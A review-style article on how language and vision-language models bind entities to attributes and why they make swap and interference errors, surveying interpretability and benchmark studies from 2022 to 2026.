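Real passages usually give more than one fact about a person, so the model has to track the relation as well as the person. For example, a passage might say that Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B arrange such facts in a grid. One direction in the activations corresponds to the order of the people and another to the order of the relations, so Berlin is in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

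When the researchers moved the activations for "Berlin" across the grid, the score for that answer was highest in its own cell and decreased smoothly towards the neighbouring cells. When they changed the index that the model was searching for, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer in the adjacent cell rose.

The grid allows for two kinds of error about where Jose lives. A model could answer "Perm", which is Sean's city, and so misbind between entities. It could also answer "Austin", which is linked to Jose by a different relation, and a test that only looks for other people's attributes would miss this error. Dai and colleagues also found that relations with similar meanings lie close together. A model should therefore confuse the job someone "works as" with the job they "serve as" more readily than it confuses the job they do with a job they hate.

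### How these mechanisms arise in training

Nobody programs binding IDs into a language model, so something about the training must favour them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and the pairings were new in each sequence. To test for binding IDs, they swapped the tag at the final word and counted how often the network gave the other entity's attribute.

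The swap worked every time when any token could serve as an entity or an attribute during training, but only 44% of the time when each token always had the same role. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it worked 23% of the time, but with larger vocabularies it almost always worked. The architecture made no difference, since even a network without attention reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data drives networks to develop abstract tags.

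A network can do well without such tags. In a related task, networks had to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. Those that had seen each token in only one role still scored near the ceiling on ordinary test items, yet swapping their internal representations of A and B changed almost none of their answers. These networks failed when the vocabulary was small and the test reversed the tokens' roles. Correct answers alone are poor evidence that a model binds abstractly. A model that relies on which words usually go together should also make different errors from one with faulty tags. It should tend to give an entity its usual attribute, whether or not anyone in the prompt has that attribute.

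It's hard to say which condition ordinary text resembles. Its vocabulary is large, but its roles are partly fixed, since "Lisbon" names a place far more often than a person. Li and Webb say it is unclear how their findings extend to large models, which train for much longer on mixed data.

### What mix-ups should each mechanism cause?

If the positional signal is faulty, the model should answer from a nearby group, and these errors should usually occur in the middle of a long list. Asked about the tenth person, the model would give the food of the ninth or eleventh. This pattern appears in the patched runs of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and it resembles the confusions people make between neighbouring items. It fits especially well with the theory that swaps in working memory come from an imprecise cue, because every pair can be intact while the positional signal that selects among them is imprecise.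 Long lists also make these errors easier to distinguish from random guesses. With 20 groups, a random wrong answer about someone in the middle would come from an adjacent group only about a tenth of the time.

A faulty lexical signal should make the model confuse similar words wherever they are in the list. Asked "What does Ann love?", the model might name the food that Anna loves, even if Anna appears ten clauses away. The reflexive mechanism could fail at two points. Asked who loves pie, the model might fetch the pointer from "tart" and name the person who loves tart. It might also fetch the right pointer but follow it to a similar name, answering "Anna" instead of "Ann".

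These predictions about similar words follow from how the mechanisms work, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test them. Their lists contained no repeated items, and they analysed only position. They found that when the word specified by the lexical or reflexive signal was missing from the prompt, the model relied on order instead, and its answers scattered around the specified group. So a failure of either signal may also appear as a confusion between neighbours. An error's distance in the list can suggest that order was involved, but it can't show which mechanism failed first.

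### From templates to natural text

The evidence comes mostly from simple, repetitive prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. The pattern was consistent, but each task used a fixed template in which every item occurred once and every sentence had the same structure. In natural text, several people can share an attribute, and the same person may be referred to by a name, a pronoun and a job title.

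Gur-Arieh and colleagues relaxed these conditions in some tests. The results stayed the same when they mixed twelve phrasings, such as "was left in box A" and "ended up in box A". They also put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. Gemma-2-2B behaved much as before when the prompt became ten times longer, but the lexical signal weakened as they added more filler. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the order signal was almost gone for the first half of the list, except for the very first group. The filler named no other entities, so a real document of that length would probably be harder for the model.

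Longer descriptions also make the binding harder to locate. When Feng and Steinhardt used one-sentence biographies instead of single-word attributes, replacing the activations for the person still had the predicted effect. Replacing those at the start of the biography did not, because the information was spread over many tokens. Dai and colleagues used a language model to write more varied passages, which they acknowledge are still synthetic. In a collection of real documents, they detected the grid only where the passages resembled their training examples. It is well established that open models can bind by order, word and pointer, but much less clear how far these mechanisms explain how models read an ordinary report or contract.

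### Frontier models

Outside researchers cannot patch the activations of a closed model, but they can test its answers. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) used sentences that force two bindings onto one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a statement such as "Alice is the one who prepares". At the word "food", the model must record both that Alice prepares the food and that Bob consumes it, so it cannot keep the two facts apart by storing them at separate token positions.

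Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and larger open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B were often wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which gives each person a separate position after the food. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were recent frontier models at the time, did best on the difficult sentences.

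The open models did well in the other two conditions, so they probably fail at binding and not at understanding the words. But Bogdan and Lindsey discarded answers other than the two objects, so every error they counted was the other object. They point out that a model could score up to 75% by storing one binding for each object and guessing the other. So the errors may be guesses about a binding the model never formed, rather than wrong bindings.

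When Qwen3-32B reads a list of characters, the tokens that describe Bob also carry information about the previous character, Alice. Bogdan and Lindsey's work on the model's internals rules out this overlap as the reason the model might wrongly name Bob when asked who has Alice's trait. The model encodes the previous character in largely separate directions, and uses this information to answer who came after Alice or whether two neighbours have opposite traits. When Bogdan and Lindsey altered the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens, the model's answer to who had that trait didn't change.

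No one knows how the frontier models handle the shared word. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that they may combine each person and verb into a single vector, keep the two facts in separate slots, or move one of the facts to the next token. The tests required an immediate answer, but models that reason in writing can first restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food", which gives each fact its own copy of "food" to attach to.

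## Do mix-ups between entities in the prompt grow with load, and where do they arise?

If bindings compete with one another, a model should make more errors as its prompt pairs more entities with attributes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how quickly recall falls. Each prompt lists pairs in the form "entity: task", followed by a query for one entity's task. The tasks are single action words from a pool of 25, and the pairings are new every time. An answer counts as correct if the model scores the right word above the other 24.

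### How many bindings can a model handle?

To compare models, Ravulapalli and Chadha rescaled each model's recall so that 1 is its own accuracy with a single pair and 0 is chance, which is 4%. They call the number of pairs at which rescaled recall falls to one half K50. Most of the models recalled a single pair more than 90% of the time, so K50 is roughly the load at which a model gets half its answers right. For 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, they found

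K50 = c × N^0.82

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. On this formula, doubling a model's size raises its capacity by about 77%. The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.25, and the 11 models come from only four families. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found the law after collecting the data, so it still needs a test on new models.

Size matters less in their broader comparison of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters. They recorded each model's threshold, the smallest load at which rescaled recall dropped below one half. The median threshold was 3 pairs for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for models with newer recipes. In the older Pythia family, it stayed between 3 and 6 while the number of parameters grew 29-fold. But the two groups overlap, since the threshold was 24 pairs for OPT-6.7B, an older model, which is the most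 the test could measure, and only 6 for the newer OLMoE.

"Recipe" covers differences in data, architecture and more, so we can't tell from the comparison what made the newer models better. Among the 11 smaller models, the recipe made no detectable difference once Ravulapalli and Chadha accounted for size, though only three of those models were new. The formula also fails for very small networks. It predicts a capacity of 0.14 pairs for a network with 5 million parameters, but a network of that size handled about 3.7 after the researchers trained it on this task. They measured the two figures differently, so the ratio between them means little, but the formula clearly describes models without special training for the task.

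These results support the prediction that errors increase with load. They don't show that the number of bindings is the cause, because a longer list also contains more tokens and puts the average pair further from the question.

### Are the extra errors swaps?

A wrong answer in this task can be any of the other 24 words, including words not in the prompt. With eight pairs in the prompt, seven of those 24 words belong to other entities, so a model that guessed at random would give a borrowed answer on 29% of its errors. With 20 pairs, the figure would be 79%. Borrowed answers therefore become more common as the load rises even if the model never confuses two entities, so a researcher has to subtract this baseline before counting any as swaps.

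Ravulapalli and Chadha examined which wrong word the model gave, and the results don't look much like misbinding. If similar entities are easier to confuse, the wrong answer should often be the task of the entity whose internal activations overlap most with those of the correct entity. This happened in 12% to 19% of failures, when chance would give 20%. Tasks from neighbouring pairs also appeared no more often than chance. The rates may be below chance because some of the wrong words weren't in the prompt at all.

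The absence of neighbour errors is surprising, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that answers cluster around the position that the model's order signal specifies. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues altered the model's activations, while Ravulapalli and Chadha recorded its natural errors, with 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's data, an entity's place in the list helped to predict whether the model would fail but not which wrong answer it would give.

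Adding 256 tokens of filler roughly halved the number of pairs that models could handle, measured against their accuracy without filler. But the filler also made a single pair harder to recall. When Ravulapalli and Chadha instead measured each model against its own single-pair accuracy with filler, the typical capacity hardly changed. Much of the apparent loss of capacity could therefore be a general loss of reliability that affects one binding as much as ten.

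### Outdated values

The load can also grow when a text keeps changing the facts about one entity, as a patient's chart does with blood pressure. When earlier learning disrupts the recall of something newer, psychologists call it *proactive interference*. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a standard test of it for language models. (They are not the Wang and Sun who studied the reversal curse.) Their prompts gave each of 46 categories, such as "landform", a series of values, such as "valley" and then "dune". The updates for different categories were mixed together in random order, and the model had to report the last value of each category.

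As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but the length of text that a model could accept had no significant effect.

Wang and Sun also ran a version that kept the length of the updates fixed and varied only the number of categories in the question. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was almost always right about two categories but less than 5% accurate when it had to report all 46. Input length can't explain this drop, though the much longer answer needed to report 46 values might contribute to it.

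The typical error connected the right entity to an attribute it used to have, and most errors were not swaps between entities. At low loads, the model usually gave a value that the same category had held shortly before the last update. At higher loads it went back to much older values, and at the highest it increasingly gave values that had never appeared. The design makes swaps between entities easy to avoid, because each category has its own kind of value. A model that retrieved "hammer" for "landform" could reject it from the meaning alone.

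People do better on this kind of task. Their accuracy levels off as outdated values accumulate, which psychologists attribute to an ability to discard old associations. Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped, and their errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Inserting a fake exchange before the last 120 updates helped more. In it, a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered, which made everything earlier look like a finished task.

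Language models also differ from people in what they remember when information conflicts. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models conflicting information, and all of them retained early information at the expense of recent information. People usually do the opposite.

### Finding the right item and using it

A decline in recall doesn't show which step failed. Suppose a model retains a binding with probability s, retrieves it successfully with probability a if it has retained it, and otherwise guesses. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that its recall is then

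p = b + (1 − b) × s × a

where b is the chance of guessing correctly. If b is 4% and recall is 52%, then s × a is one half. The model might have lost half the bindings and retrieved all the others, or kept every binding and failed to retrieve half of them. The answers would look the same.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked inside models to separate such steps. Gong gave 15 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the N-back task, a test of human working memory in which a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Gong measured performance by *sensitivity*, which is 0 at chance and rises as the answers separate matches from non-matches more clearly. Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 for one letter back to 0.52 for six.

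The models made more errors on *lures*, non-matching letters that had appeared close to the right distance back but not at it. In the two-back task, for example, a letter that appeared three places earlier is a lure. The models wrongly answered "match" to 79% of lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches. Gong builds on *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which linked similar errors to overlap between the model's representations of different letters.

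The lure errors have two obvious explanations. Attention may spread from the target to its neighbours, so that the model reads the wrong letter. Or attention may land on the target while the content of other letters interferes with the decision. Gong tested these explanations by identifying the attention heads that matter most for the task and checking where they attended when the model was wrong.

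When a model missed a true match, those heads attended at least as much to the target as to its neighbours on 84% to 93% of trials, so the model usually answered "no match" despite locating the right letter. When it wrongly accepted a lure, a neighbouring position received more attention than the target on 91% to 96% of trials. Gong attributes this to the heads searching for the letter itself, wherever it last appeared. On a lure trial that letter is at the wrong distance, so attending to it is normal, and the mistake is treating it as a match.

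To avoid the mistake, the model needs information about the letter's distance. A linear probe on the residual stream identified 95% of the lure errors as lures in the two-back task and 86% in the three-back task. But how strongly the model favored "match" or "no match" separated lures from true matches only slightly better than chance, so the model had computed where the letter was but made little use of that information.

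Gong then changed the models' activations to test which problem mattered more:

| Change | Median effect on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Halve the letter information of every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
| Sharpen attention in the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove a random set of directions of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information instead | −1.54 |

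Weakening the other letters reduced false alarms and barely changed the number of correctly detected matches. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, it raised sensitivity on the three-back task from 1.60 to 3.38, which is higher than the model's normal score on the two-back task.

This is good evidence that the other letters cause the errors, but weaker evidence about how they do so. Weakening every letter except the target also weakens the lure, which should prevent a false alarm even if the model was reading the lure by mistake. And sharper attention could hardly help on trials where attention was already on the lure. The strongest support for Gong's view comes from the missed matches and the probe, because both show the model failing to use information it had.

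A lure error also isn't a swap in the usual sense, because the model answers only yes or no and can't give one entity's attribute to another. The model does treat a letter as if it were in a different position, which resembles a failure to bind the letter to its position. But the probe finds the right position on most of these trials, so the model seems to bind the two correctly and go wrong only when it uses the binding.

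### Wrong words and missing answers

In the task that Karim and colleagues used, the prompt assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, so a true swap is possible. They divide errors into two kinds. In a *gating error*, the model produces something, such as punctuation, that is not one of about 50 candidate words. In a *wrong-candidate error*, it produces a candidate other than the one assigned to KEY1. Wrong-candidate errors made up 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors with 256 tokens of filler and 98% with 512 tokens.

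Karim and colleagues call these binding errors, but the classification doesn't show that they are. Forty-eight of the candidates were distractors assigned to neither key, so a wrong candidate need not be the word assigned to KEY2. The filler also affected the results, because it repeated the competing word 12 times. When the researchers replaced it with a single repeated token, 79% of the errors at 256 tokens and 99% at 512 were gating errors. Wrong-candidate errors therefore dominated partly because of how the researchers built the prompts.

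They also tested whether repetition alone misleads the model, using a prompt that assigned a word only to KEY1 and filler that again repeated a competing word 12 times. At 256 tokens, the right word scored higher than every other candidate on 91% of trials. When KEY2 also had a value, this fell to 16%. Adding a second assignment evidently causes many more errors than repeating a competing word, as one would expect if the two bindings compete.

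The model may instead be copying the last word that appeared in the same format as the answer, without confusing the two keys. The line that assigns a word to KEY2 has that format and comes after the line for KEY1. Putting KEY1 last on half the trials would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Is the right binding still there?

The probe recovered KEY1's word on 74% of wrong-candidate errors at 256 tokens, but on only 39% at 512. As the distance grows, the model seems to lose some of the information as well as failing to use it. Since there were only two assigned words, the probe may simply have detected the one the model didn't choose.

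Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari largely avoid this problem in *Legible Failures* (2026). They analysed the errors of 14 models on the entity-and-task prompts, with eight pairs and 64 tokens of filler. When a model was wrong, a linear probe recovered the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight tasks at random. When they changed only the entity in the question, the probe's answer tended to change to that entity's task. This couldn't happen if the probe only detected which words were in the prompt or which came last.

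The average accuracy is 32%, much lower than 74%. If the probe picks at random among the eight tasks when it can't detect the binding, 32% accuracy means that it detects the binding on only about 22% of errors. On the rest, the model may never have formed the binding, may have lost it, or may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Accuracy also varies widely between models. The probe recovered the right task on 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors but did no better than chance on those of the weakest models.

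When a later instruction in the prompt replaced an entity's task, the probe did little better than chance on the errors. This suggests that confusion over outdated values, as in Wang and Sun's experiments, may have a different cause from confusion over a fixed list.

### Repair by restating the binding

If the model has the right binding but isn't using it, a reminder should help. Karim and colleagues inserted the correct assignment into the filler every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the reminders raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. This gain is weak evidence about what had gone wrong, because the reminders repeat the answer closer to the question and would help just as much if the model had completely lost the original binding. A reminder in the same format with irrelevant content would show how much the format contributes. Karim and colleagues designed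 such a control but report results only for the correct reminders.

In a fairer test, Ravulapalli and colleagues used the probe to read a binding from the model's activations and added it to the prompt before the question, without checking whether it was right. Accuracy across six models rose by an average of 20.5 percentage points. Restating a wrong task in the same format lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, so the gain depended on the reminder's content. Only OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which already answered 94% of questions correctly, got slightly worse.

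They also intervened in the residual stream. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they shifted the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 16.8 points on average, while random shifts of the same size corrected few errors. Some errors therefore arise late enough to be corrected using information already in the activations.

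### Attention and MLP layers

Karim and colleagues used activation patching to find which parts of the model caused the wrong answers. They paired prompts that had the same keys and values but different filler, so that the model succeeded on one and failed on the other. Copying the output of a single late attention layer from the successful run into the failed one restored at most 18% to 36% of the lost preference for the right word, depending on the model. Copying the output of the last MLPs often made things worse. They conclude that late attention brings in the right binding and late MLPs counteract it.

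Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, also found that errors about graphs and tables supplied as text in the prompt went together with a failure of the MLP layers to represent the supplied facts. The role of attention varied more from task to task. But in their account, the model falls back on what it learned in training. For example, if a table gives a company a new director and the model names the old one, it has ignored the table and need not have confused two rows. Errors about in-context facts can therefore come from stored facts, and a study that only counts wrong answers would not separate these errors from swaps.

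### Comparison with Treisman's account

In feature integration theory, attention joins the features of an object. Overload leaves some features unjoined, and they can then recombine. The results on load roughly fit this theory, because models make more errors with more pairs. But attention means something different in a transformer. A model applies it at every token and can use the whole prompt when it answers, while the people in Treisman's experiments had about a fifth of a second to look.

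The internal evidence fits the theory less well. A probe can sometimes recover the right binding when a model errs, which shouldn't be possible if the error came from a failure to form bindings. Swap errors in human working memory are a closer parallel, particularly on the view that people remember each pairing but retrieve the wrong one. Gong compares the models to theories of human memory in which items remain available but compete when they are used.

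These experiments don't rule out failures of the kind Treisman proposed. For most of the errors Ravulapalli and colleagues analysed, the probe did not find the right binding. The best candidates may be the errors on Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences, which force the model to record two bindings at one word, but those errors could also be guesses.

### How well do stronger models do?

The simplest of these tasks are now too easy to reveal much. In the eight-pair task, Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of questions correctly, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct answered 94.3%. Instruction tuning seems to help, since OLMo-2-7B scored 68.7% without it. Both of the stronger models fell to about 89% with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. Gemma-2-2b-it, a much smaller model, was almost always right about KEY1 even after 1,024 tokens of filler. But its accuracy at that distance was 44% when the prompt repeatedly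 reassigned a single key and the model had to give the key's first value.

All of these are fairly small open models. Wang and Sun tested much larger ones, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found the same decline with outdated values. But they finished in May 2025, and far stronger models have appeared since. Such results can date quickly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled with Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded.

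Highly accurate models leave few errors to study. Qwen2.5-14B made only about four errors per 200 questions, too few for Ravulapalli and colleagues to tell whether the right binding was still present when the model answered wrongly. Among the models they could analyse, the more accurate ones tended to have more errors in which the right binding was still present. This suggests that the remaining errors of strong models may often be failures to use a binding.

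Even rare errors can matter when a task depends on several facts. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that accuracy on single questions only sets limits on how often a model retrieves every binding it needs. A model that answers 97.9% of single questions correctly would get all eight pairs in a prompt right between 83% and 98% of the time, depending on whether its errors fall in different prompts or cluster in the same ones.

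## Do models that read images make illusory conjunctions?

Images allow the most literal test of the analogy, because researchers can show a model the same displays that psychologists show people. A vision language model cuts a picture into small patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes the vectors together with the words of the question. If the model is shown a red L and a black T and reports a red T, it has made an illusory conjunction in almost the original sense.

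### Search, counting and description

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks of this kind, starting with visual search. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right, even with 50 distractors. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, only the combination of colour and shape distinguished it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more objects were added. People show the same contrast when they have to answer quickly.

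The models also counted up to five objects well, but their accuracy dropped sharply with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same.

In the third task, the models listed the objects in a scene. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of confusion by counting *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that recombined their features could report a yellow X. Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

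Campbell and colleagues infer that objects interfere with one another because the model represents them with the same features. If so, showing fewer objects at once should reduce the interference. In a test with three pairs of objects, GPT-4v identified all the features in 85% of problems when all the pairs were in one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own image.

This is good evidence of interference, but it doesn't show how many errors were illusory conjunctions. The score for descriptions was the number of edits needed to correct the model's list, so a forgotten object raised the score just as a yellow X would. When all the objects look the same, the counting errors can't be swaps of colour or shape, because swapping features between identical objects changes nothing.

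### Visual search in later models

The best models are now accurate at conjunction search, at least in displays of moderate size. Wick (2026, *Do vision-language models search like humans?*) asked models whether a display contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o (50% correct) and o4-mini (54%) performed at chance level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%, or 98% when it could reason first, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98%.

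Illusory conjunctions should appear in this task as false alarms, since a red L and a black T can combine into a red T. Wick found almost none. Nearly all the errors were misses, so GPT-4o scored 50% by answering "no" to almost every display. In a different task, Claude Opus 4.8 reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 displays that contained only vertical bars. These false alarms were feature errors, since the displays contained no tilt that could be combined with another feature.

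*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that look more like illusory conjunctions. In the study, 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models searched the same displays for a yellow square. The conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, and their error rates had a correlation of 0.82. When the other shapes were yellow circles and blue squares, the models missed at most 9% of the targets, but they reported a yellow square in more than half of the largest displays that didn't have one.

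A tendency to say "present" would produce the same result, and two further conditions favour that explanation. In one, a third of the objects were blue circles, and the models made more errors than with the original display. If colours and shapes recombined at random, the models should have made fewer errors, if anything, because any given object would become a yellow square only a ninth of the time, compared with a quarter in the original display. The other condition used three-dimensional scenes where the target also differed from some distractors in texture. There the bias reversed, and the models missed up to 79% of the targets and almost never gave a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to one answer when a display is too complex.

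Crowded pictures remain hard even for stronger models. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) asked models about the attributes of one object among an average of 48 others of the same kind. On real photographs, the best model, GPT-5, scored 53%, while people scored 89%. Marking the object in the picture raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average, so part of the difficulty is finding the object from a long description. Mundra and colleagues did not trace the wrong answers to other objects, so they could be misbindings, misperceptions or guesses.

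### Attributes borrowed from similar objects

In the August 2026 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, between 29% (Gemini-3.5-Flash) and 75% (LLaVA-1.5) of the wrong answers were true of another object in the group, which the scoring rule counts as misbinding. Most of the other wrong answers were true of no object in the group (out-of-set).

The rule overcounts misbindings for some questions. When the question is "Where is the red car?", a wrong position is normally that of another car, so the rule automatically counts the error as a misbinding. The table also gives the rate for questions that ask for a colour. The last column gives the rate for those same questions after Xu and colleagues cropped the picture to the target and a narrow margin. All figures are percentages of questions.

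| Model | Borrowed, all questions | Out-of-set, all questions | Borrowed, colour questions | Borrowed, colour questions, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.0 | 7.9 | 34.3 | 15.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.6 | 6.9 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.0 | 7.4 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7 | 7.1 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
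| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 5.8 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

The cropped pictures can serve as a baseline. They show at most fragments of the neighbouring cars, so a model that still gives another car's colour has probably misjudged the target's colour or guessed. For LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM, about half of the borrowed answers disappeared, which suggests that the other cars had caused them. The rate hardly changed for InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and it rose slightly for the two strongest models. Most of the borrowed answers from these four models may therefore not come from confusion between visible objects. The baseline is rough, because cropping also enlarges the target and requires a different question.

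Even the answers that disappeared may not be misbindings. To give the colour of the third car from the left, a model has to find that car, and cropping the image removes this step. If the model miscounts and correctly reads the colour of the second car, it has chosen the wrong car but still bound every colour to the right one. Miscounting would also explain why borrowed answers come from neighbouring objects more often than chance predicts.

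### How models bind features in images

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that Qwen2-VL-7B binds features by location. To describe an object, the model first locates it, then uses its position as an index to retrieve the colour and shape from the image patches there. When the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects in the layers that retrieve features, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. This experiment is the visual counterpart of Feng and Steinhardt's experiment with binding IDs.

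The position signal was weaker when objects shared features. With 16 objects, the model correctly described the missing object 79% of the time when colours and shapes were varied, but 59% when there were only four of each. Replacing the weak signal with an average signal from the varied scenes raised accuracy to 70%. The weaker signal therefore caused about half of the drop in accuracy. This is the best evidence that shared features disrupt binding itself, though it comes from one small model.

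Assouel and colleagues could not say why shared features weaken the signal. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, objects that share a colour or a shape have overlapping representations, and attention goes mainly to distractors that share a feature with the target. Any sensible search would start with those objects, so the attention pattern alone is weak evidence of interference. They got a stronger result by training models to write down the coordinates of each object in turn before answering, which eliminated binding errors on their tasks.

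When a model errs, the patches may still contain the information about which features belong together. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an image encoder, the component that turns patches into vectors. They used the probes to estimate how much each representation reduced the uncertainty about which colour-shape combinations were present. The full set of patch vectors reduced it by 92%, and the single vector that summarises the image reduced it by 48%. Vision language models usually receive the patch vectors, so the language model should have most of the information it needs, but the probes don't show whether it uses that information.

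### Training on near misses

One proposed remedy is to train models on *hard negatives*, wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, a controlled study from November 2026, tested the effects of this training with 2,860 questions on spatial relations, attributes, counting and part-whole relations. Each question has two wrong options. In attribute questions, the *near* option is the colour of another object in the picture and the *far* option is an unrelated colour. The near option is therefore a borrowed answer, while the far option is closer to a feature error.

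Training mainly improved spatial judgements. On a separate benchmark, accuracy on spatial relations rose by 3.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, 23.1 for LLaVA-NeXT and 6.0 for Idefics2. Counting accuracy on that benchmark improved only for LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2, and only after training on spatial questions alone.

Attribute binding didn't clearly improve. LLaVA-1.5's score on attribute questions fell from 73.3% to 72.4%. Idefics2 got better at them when a grey rectangle replaced the picture, so it had learned to guess from the wording. LLaVA-1.5 also became more inclined to say that an object was present. On the hardest version of a test for absent objects, its share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62%, although "yes" was correct for only half the questions.

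With the grey rectangle in place of the picture, the three models still answered 61% to 84% of the part-whole questions correctly, because wrong options such as "the pants are wearing the man" are implausible. Accuracy on these questions is therefore a poor measure of binding.

Across 200 pictures, accuracy on the study's questions had almost no correlation with how often LLaVA-1.5 was wrong about which objects were present (r ≈ −0.05). This doesn't support a common reason for this kind of training, the belief that binding failures lead models to invent objects. A weak link is still possible, because the study asked so few questions about each picture.

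### From images to text

Models bind with similar tags in images and text, though the tag largely reflects order in text and location in images.

However, the errors can arise differently in models that read images and models that read text. A vision language model receives all of a picture's features at once and must work out which belong together, often from patches that contain parts of two objects. A sentence such as "The T is black" states the pairing. A vision language model can also mistake green for blue or miss an object, and these errors occur before binding. A model reading text receives "green" and "blue" as different tokens, so it has no equivalent of seeing them unclearly.

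Errors on images and text also follow different patterns. With images, models bind features less accurately when objects share features, and when a model answers with another object's feature, that object is a neighbour somewhat more often than chance would predict. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests on text, neither similarity nor closeness predicted which wrong answer a model gave.

Turning a picture into text helps some models but not others. When Xu and colleagues had models list each object with its colour before answering, InternVL3's borrowed answers fell from 14.0% to 9.7% of questions, but LLaVA-1.5's accuracy also fell, from 54% to 32%. A cleaner comparison would give one model the same scene as a picture and as sentences. Swaps only with the picture would suggest a fault in vision or in the step that passes visual information to the language model, while swaps with both would suggest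 a shared weakness in binding.

No such comparison is possible for stored facts, which the prompt doesn't contain.

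## Can facts about different entities get mixed in a model's weights?

A model uses the same weights for every entity, so whether two entities' stored facts can mix depends on how the model retrieves the right attribute for a name.

### How a model recalls a stored fact

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a model should continue with "Apple". Its early layers build a representation of the company at the last token of the name, and later layers extract the requested attribute from it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) pointed to the importance of that token, because edits to a stored fact worked best there, in the middle layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then described the process in three steps:

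1. Early MLPs add many of the entity's attributes to the residual stream at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation, in this case ownership, moves to the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to fetch the matching attribute from the name.

They found this by stopping the last position in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models, from attending to particular words. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers, so in their account the relation comes before the attribute.

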